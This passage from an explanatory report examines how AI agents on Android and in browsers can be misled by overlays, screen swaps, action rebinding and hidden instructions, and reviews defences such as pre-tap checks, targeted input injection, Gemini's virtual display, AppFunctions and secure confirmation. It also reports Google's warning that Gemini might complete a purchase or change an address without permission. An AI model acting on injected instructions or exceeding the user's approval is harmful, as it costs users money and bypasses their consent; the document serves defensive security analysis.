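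The browser monitor can't detect a window that another program opens over the browser, and Xu's program can't detect a change in the page that leaves the picture the same. An agent could use both to cover these gaps, but it would then get false alarms from both.

A similar monitor should be possible on Android, at least for agents that run as accessibility services, since these already receive notices of screen changes. It would depend on the quality of each app's element tree, and no published study seems to have tried it.

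### The fraction of a second that remains

In both systems, the check and the click are separate steps, so the screen can still change between them. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds. If the model takes 10 seconds to decide, the monitor makes the period of risk about 77 times shorter.

The researchers also estimated how often a change could still get through. Suppose the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds, and the remaining interval lasts *w* seconds. If *w* is shorter than the range of thinking times, a change at a time chosen in advance falls inside the interval with a probability of at most

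*w* / (*b* − *a*)

Their agent took between 10 and 15 seconds, a 5-second range, so the theoretical maximum rate of acting on a changed page is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In the tests, the agent did so in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change always came at the same moment, and in 3 of 1,000 when the moment varied. The paper doesn't explain why these rates are about a tenth of the maximum.

The protection comes partly from the agent's irregular timing. If the thinking time varied by only one second, the formula would give a maximum of 13% instead of 2.6%. Developers who make their agents faster and more consistent will therefore also need to shorten the interval between check and action.

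When an attempt fails, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user. This deters an attacker only if the user takes the alerts seriously, which is unlikely if advertisements cause several a day.

### Checking which app is in front

On Android, an agent could instead check the foreground app again just before each tap. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the foreground activity before and after each action, and taking a new screenshot if the activity isn't the expected one. They also suggest keeping a list of the apps that a task should involve, but they did not test any of these recommendations.

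Checking the screen before the action is more important than checking afterwards, which can only reveal that the agent has already bought something. The earlier check would detect most cases of action rebinding. A list of expected apps would be more useful in this check than if it only limited which apps the agent may choose to open.

This check should also cause fewer false alarms than comparing pictures, because clocks, videos and advertisements inside an app don't change which app is in front. If the foreground app changes unexpectedly, for instance because of an incoming call, the agent has good reason to stop.

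But the check does not detect changes within the app. A price can rise, or a "Delete" button can move to where "Save" used to be, while the same app stays in front. Checking the activity as well would detect some of these changes, but an app can show very different content within one activity. The check can also miss an overlay, which can take the tap without becoming the foreground app.

A short interval also remains between Android's answer and the tap, and no one seems to have measured it.

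### Sending a tap to a named app

To remove that interval, Android would have to check the target while delivering the tap. According to Qian and colleagues, action rebinding is possible partly because agents can't tie an action to a particular app or button. Android already has a way to tie an action to an app, but Google built it for other purposes.

The Android Open Source Project's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* describes a targeted mode for injected input, in which the sender of a tap also provides the number that Android uses to identify the intended app. In the code, which OmniROM reproduces in full, the dispatcher finds the window at the tap's coordinates and checks whether the window's owner has that number. If it doesn't, the dispatcher drops the tap and reports a "target mismatch".

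The change dates from 2022. That spring, *Reland* (Pradhan, 2022) restored part of it after Google had withdrawn an earlier version. At first, other apps could still learn that a touch had occurred outside their windows, though not where. A later correction in OmniROM's *Prevent targeted injection into non-owned windows* limits the whole event to the named app.

This is much stronger than checking which app is in front, because the dispatcher checks the window that will receive the tap. In the earlier example, where a notes app opens a shopping app, the agent would name the notes app as its target. The dispatcher would find the shopping app's window where the tap would land and drop the tap, however long the model took. The same rule should stop an agent from answering a call by mistake or pressing a button on another app's overlay. It would also stop a tap meant for a game from reaching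 an invisible browser, as in TapTrap.

Agents can't generally use this mode yet. Android's public interface for automated testing has a method for injecting input, but according to Google's documentation, the method accepts only the event and a choice of whether to wait for the result, so the caller can't name an app. The Android Open Source Project confirms that input sent this way can go to any window. Injecting input into other apps also requires a permission that Android gives only to the system and to the command line that the debug bridge uses.

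The check already exists, so Google could presumably offer it to agents without redesigning the dispatcher. The command that agents send through the debug bridge would need an option to specify the target app, as would the gestures sent by agents that run as accessibility services. A company that builds an agent into its own phones may already be able to use the internal mode, but none seems to have said whether it does.

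The agent would still have to name the right app. Some screens in a normal task, such as a permission prompt or a page for choosing a photo, belong to a different app, and the agent would need to recognize each one and name that app instead. An agent that named whichever app was in its latest screenshot would be protected from changes after the screenshot, but it would still be fooled by a false screen that was already there when the screenshot was taken.

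### Naming the button too

Checking the app's name before sending an action isn't enough, because the wrong button in the right app can still empty a shopping basket or delete a file. Tools for testing websites already deal with part of this problem. Playwright, one such tool, waits until the named element has stayed in the same place for two animation frames, then checks that the element would receive the click rather than something covering it, according to its documentation. The standard for controlling browsers requires a similar safeguard. According to a Mozilla bug report, a click should produce an "element click intercepted" error if something else covers the centre of the element.

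These checks are meant to help developers find bugs, so they aren't designed to catch deliberate deception. For example, Playwright treats a completely transparent element as visible. It also can't distinguish a fault from the behavior of some legitimate pages, which cover a button when the pointer reaches it. Testers can force the click in that case. An agent shouldn't have that option, because it might use it whenever the safeguard blocked a click.

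Naming the element helps agents when the layout changes. Of the 10 agents that Jiang and colleagues tested, the three that acted on named elements made no mistakes in the five cases where this happened, while the seven that clicked on coordinates failed in all five. If a named element disappeared, the action usually failed instead of landing on something else. But all 10 agents failed when a price changed or a login code expired, because the button was still the one they had meant to press.

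It would be harder for Android to check which button a tap will press than which app will receive it. The dispatcher sends each tap to a window, and the app that owns the window works out which button was pressed. The app's interface code would therefore have to compare the button under the tap with the one the agent named, and reject the tap if they didn't match. This would work only in apps that give their buttons stable identifiers, which many complex apps don't.

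The system would also have to check that the button is visible. Google's experimental operating system, Fuchsia, can send injected touches to a named target, but according to its documentation, this "by itself, does not confer immunity against UI redress attacks", the family that includes clickjacking and tapjacking. The target can receive a touch while another app's window hides it. A button that was visible in the agent's screenshot may be hidden by the time the tap arrives.

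Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition. The agent might specify the button, its position and its important properties, and the browser would click only if all of these still matched. Otherwise it would return an error, and the agent would look at the page again. The browser could also briefly freeze the area around the button while the agent checks and clicks. Both options would need changes to browsers, and the researchers did not build either.

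A limit order on a stock exchange works in a similar way. The buyer sets a maximum price, and the exchange doesn't complete the purchase above it, even if the price changes before the order arrives. An agent buying a plane ticket could send a limit of $600 with its tap. The airline's app would have to enforce the limit, because Android has no way to identify which number on the screen is the total. The limit should come from the user's original request, since a misleading page could otherwise lead the agent to raise it.

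## Agents built into the phone: separate displays, app interfaces and human approval

Independent developers can't make Android check which app an agent's tap will reach, but a company that builds an agent into the phone can change the operating system. Google's Gemini now operates some apps on a display separate from the screen the user is holding. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has built its Doubao assistant into Nubia phones. Most of what is known about the two assistants' protections comes from the companies or from people who have read Android's code. Nobody seems to have published a test of overlay or screen-swap attacks on either assistant.

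### How Gemini uses an app

Gemini's app automation launched in March 2026 on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, with six food and ride apps, and later came to Google's Pixel 10. It uses an Android framework that Google's *Android Computer Control* describes as open only to assistants preloaded on the phone. The assistant requests a session with up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission. The apps then run one at a time on a virtual display, which exists in the phone's memory rather than on the physical screen. Gemini takes screenshots of that display and sends it taps, swipes and text. According to aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unsigned guide to Android's source code, an agent can also read the element tree there.

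The user can keep using the phone, watch the agent's display live, stop the task or take over. Android Authority's *Android's new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), based on early code, reported that the phone must be unlocked when a session starts, but the virtual display can stay unlocked after the user locks the phone.

Google also decides which apps an assistant may use. Its rules for phone makers, in *VirtualDeviceManager*, let an agent automate an app only if the agent is on an approved list, the app is on a second approved list and not on a list of banned apps, and the user has agreed. Phone makers may tighten these lists but not loosen them.

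Google hadn't published the list of apps, but *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports 114 in the stable version of Android 17 and 20 more in a test version. Each entry combines the app's internal name with its signing certificate, which identifies the publisher, so a modified copy of a listed app doesn't qualify. This would exclude the kind of app that Qian and colleagues used for action rebinding.

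### What a separate display removes

Most overlay attacks depend on the attacker and the target sharing a screen. An overlay on the phone's main display shouldn't appear in Gemini's screenshots or interfere with its taps, because Gemini works on a separate display. This separation should also prevent an agent from answering an incoming call by mistake, because the call screen appears on the user's display while the agent's tap still lands in the messaging app.

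A background app would also have trouble putting a false screen on the agent's display. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Activity launch policy*, an ordinary app can open its own screens on a virtual display only if it created that display, with exceptions for system components. Google doesn't explain whether an app with the overlay permission could draw on the agent's display, so somebody should test that before relying on the display for protection.

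Action rebinding is harder to rule out because the malicious app is one the agent is already using. utzcoz (2026), a developer's analysis of Android's source code, describes a strict mode in which only the apps named for the session can open on the virtual display. If a notes app tried to open a shopping app there, Android would block it, and the agent's tap couldn't reach the purchase button. Android itself enforces this limit, but not the lists of permitted apps that Qian and colleagues studied.

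In March 2026 the strict mode still depended on a feature flag. An older mode blocked only Android's permission prompts and let everything else open. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises that Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows. That is consistent with strict mode but doesn't show that it is turned on for every phone. Even for strict mode, the published description includes nothing that would stop one permitted app from opening another in the same session, so allowing one app per session is safer than allowing several.

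The virtual display also avoids some smaller problems. Animations are off, so TapTrap can't use its fading screen. The code that aospbooks describes passes screenshots to the assistant through memory instead of through a file in shared storage that another app could alter. The newer text-entry method sends text directly to the active field, so the agent doesn't have to broadcast it to other apps, as some open-source agents do.

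### What remains inside the permitted app

There is still a delay between the agent's screenshot and its tap. The framework's basic tap command takes a pair of coordinates, so the agent can tap the wrong place if a button moves within the app during that delay. Google doesn't seem to have published how long the delay is for Gemini.

The framework does have a signal meant to indicate when the screen has settled, but in the version utzcoz examined, this was only a timer. It waited 2 seconds after a tap, 2.5 after a swipe and 3 after opening an app, whatever was on the screen. A comment in the code marks the timer as temporary. If a price changed after the timer ran out, the agent would miss the change unless it took another screenshot.

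A separate display doesn't protect an agent from a seller's misleading product description or a stranger's message, because the permitted app really does contain that text. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that hidden instructions in an app could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation or change the delivery address. Its list of apps includes Slack and Outlook, which are full of other people's messages, although Siddiqui found that automation doesn't yet work in every listed app.

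Outside tests of deceptive content don't establish how well Gemini's safeguards work. Most of Jin and colleagues' adapted attacks misled an agent that used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they ran research frameworks on simulated phones, without any protections Google adds to its own product. Google says outside experts have audited key parts of its AI security architecture, but it doesn't say which parts or what the experts found.

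### ByteDance's Doubao phones

ByteDance released a preview of its phone assistant on the Nubia M153 in December 2025. The assistant had the system permission to inject input into other apps. One expert quoted in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* said it was set up as if it were part of the operating system.

A consumer version followed in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, reported that phone operation was still in beta and worked through simulated taps and supported tools. The assistant reads the screen from screenshots.

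The evidence that Doubao uses a separate display is weaker than the evidence for Gemini. A teardown, besthub.dev's *Inside the AI Phone*, found that the assistant creates a virtual screen with the same resolution as the real one and reads the picture directly from graphics memory. If that is right, an overlay on the main screen should matter as little to Doubao as to Gemini. But the teardown doesn't establish which other apps can open screens on the virtual display, which determines whether action rebinding would work.

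ByteDance's security whitepaper (in Phala's English translation, *Doubao Phone*, 2025) is mostly about encryption and privacy. ByteDance also promises a second confirmation for six kinds of high-risk action, including payments, permission changes and anything irreversible. A cloud service filters the model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection. The whitepaper gives no test results for either measure.

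Researchers have studied Doubao, but they seem to have looked at other questions. *ActReal* (2026) cites an analysis by Zou and colleagues that covers the assistant's identity and external interfaces and proposes a more tightly controlled design called Aura.

Other makers' agents are harder to assess. Samsung's newest phones run Gemini's automation, so the description above applies to them, but not necessarily to Samsung's own Bixby. Zhang and colleagues left Bixby and Apple's iOS out of their study because the two use different privileges. The researchers note that iOS doesn't let apps draw overlays at all, which would remove one family of attacks without a separate display.

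### Functions instead of taps

An agent doesn't need a screen if the app offers the action directly. Android's AppFunctions lets developers publish functions, such as creating a note or finding a photo, and describe the information each one requires. On the Galaxy S26, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of a cat, and Samsung Gallery returns them without opening.

The agent finds a suitable function in an index on the phone, then sends Android the name of the app, the name of the function and the details. Android checks:

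- who is calling, and whether that agent is on an approved list
- whether the agent has access to this app, which the user can grant or refuse and the system can grant in advance
- whether an employer's policy forbids the call
- whether the app has the function turned on.

Android connects to the app only after this, and the app also receives the identity of the calling agent. The agent gets back structured data, or an error if something failed. Android keeps a record of the call for seven days.

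This removes tapjacking for the actions it covers, because the agent no longer taps a point on the screen where another window could receive the tap. A function can also include conditions that a tap can't, such as the price limit on a plane ticket described earlier.

A misled model can still call the wrong function, or call the right one with the wrong details. If a function returns the text of an email, the model also receives any malicious instructions in it. The call doesn't appear on screen either, so the user can't spot a mistake there.

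The main limit of app interfaces is coverage, because each developer has to write the functions that agents call. In February 2026, Google wrote that Gemini could already use these functions for calendars, notes and tasks. For apps without them, Google offers screen automation, so Gemini uses the riskier method for food orders, rides and shopping, where mistakes cost money.

### How an app can refuse

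With AppFunctions, a developer can decline to take part by publishing no functions, or turn off a single function later. Computer Control gives developers less say. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* states that the preloaded assistant is in control. According to Google's guide for apps, developers don't need to change anything, and the guide doesn't describe a way to opt out. Google could add an app to its list of banned apps, but the guide doesn't explain how a developer would request this.

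ByteDance has published rules, called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, that let an app declare whether it accepts automation. For 30 days from September 14, 2026, Doubao would operate other companies' apps only if they had agreed. After that, it would gradually start operating apps that hadn't answered, depending on how risky they were, but not those that had refused. A reporter who tried the phone in the first week for 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) couldn't get it to operate WeChat, Taobao or the delivery app Meituan.

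By the end of the 30 days, 151 apps had rejected Doubao, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. They included the payment app Alipay, but also the rival AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, so the total is weak evidence about security. Companies that earn money from advertising also have a commercial reason to refuse, because they need people to look at the screen themselves.

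The protocol works only because Doubao follows it. WeChat and several banks restricted the assistant themselves in December 2025, before the protocol was available. ByteDance then announced limits on Doubao's use in financial apps, some games and schemes that pay users for activity, according to TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025).

Developers can also use Android's older setting that keeps a screen out of screenshots. This might stop an agent from reading a bank balance, but it doesn't block taps. Google's guide doesn't specify whether the setting applies to pictures of the virtual display. The setting also may not affect an assistant that reads graphics memory directly, as Doubao reportedly does.

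### Who decides when to ask

In Google's design, Android, rather than the model, asks the user whether the assistant may use an app, so a misled model can't skip the question. Android also keeps permission prompts off the virtual display, so the agent never gets one to approve. This works much better against the over-generous approvals described earlier than telling a model to be careful.

But permission to use an app covers everything Gemini might do in it, and a user who chooses "Always allow" won't be asked again. After that, Gemini decides when to stop for the user. Google says Gemini may hand over control at points such as passwords, payment details and final transactions, and that it "aims to" ask before sending a message or changing an address. Google warns on the same page that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and says the user is responsible if it does.

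In ordinary use, Gemini seems to hand control to the user when it recognises a checkout page. Siddiqui asked it to order food through the delivery app Zomato, and it filled the basket, then left the payment to him. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, had the same experience with groceries and coffee. Neither journalist was trying to deceive Gemini, so their tests don't show what happens when an app disguises its checkout page.

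ByteDance's six categories have the same weakness. The whitepaper doesn't explain how the assistant recognises that a button belongs to one of them. A fixed rule would be safer where one is possible. For instance, the phone could block all use of stored payment cards by an agent.

### Who draws the question

The system draws the dialog that grants an assistant access to an app. In the code that utzcoz examined, the system discards taps on that dialog if they pass through another app's overlay. This protects the user from the original form of tapjacking, but not from an overlay that shows a false message beside the button without covering it.

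The later questions come from less reliable sources. Gemini writes its own plan for the task and asks the user to confirm it in the chat, so if the model has been misled, it still writes the question the user answers. At the end, the user sees the shop's real checkout page, with the total and the address. This is safer than approving a summary, because the page comes from the shop even if the model has been misled.

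Zhang and colleagues point out that Android gives independent agents no trustworthy mark that distinguishes a real system dialog from an overlay. They suggest signing dialogs cryptographically or drawing the most sensitive ones in a protected part of the phone.

Android Protected Confirmation, introduced with Android 9 in 2018, is close to the second idea. A banking app passes a short statement, such as the payee and the amount, to secure hardware that runs separately from Android. The hardware displays the statement, waits for the user to press a physical button, and signs the exact words so that the bank can check them. Other apps can't draw over the prompt, and an agent's injected tap can't approve it. The bank's app supplies the wording, so a misled agent can't reword it.

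Support is optional for phone makers, and each developer has to build it into their app. Few phones other than Google's Pixels seem to have offered it. Google's guides to Computer Control and Gemini's automation don't mention it, and the tasks they describe end on an ordinary checkout page.

### Whether anyone reads it

A secure prompt still depends on the user's attention. On its help page, Google calls monitoring tasks "the most important way to protect against risk". Yet when it launched the feature, Google promised that Gemini would work in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone". Few people will monitor a task for long while using their phone for something else. Singh did watch, but because the feature was new and fascinating.

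Asking for approval once, just before payment, is therefore a sensible compromise. It interrupts the user just before a mistake would cost money, without wearing them out with earlier questions. But they have to check a basket they didn't fill. Siddiqui's order reached the checkout with a free dessert in it, which was welcome, but an unwanted item or a different address would have appeared on the same page. No study seems to have measured how often people catch such errors in an agent's work.
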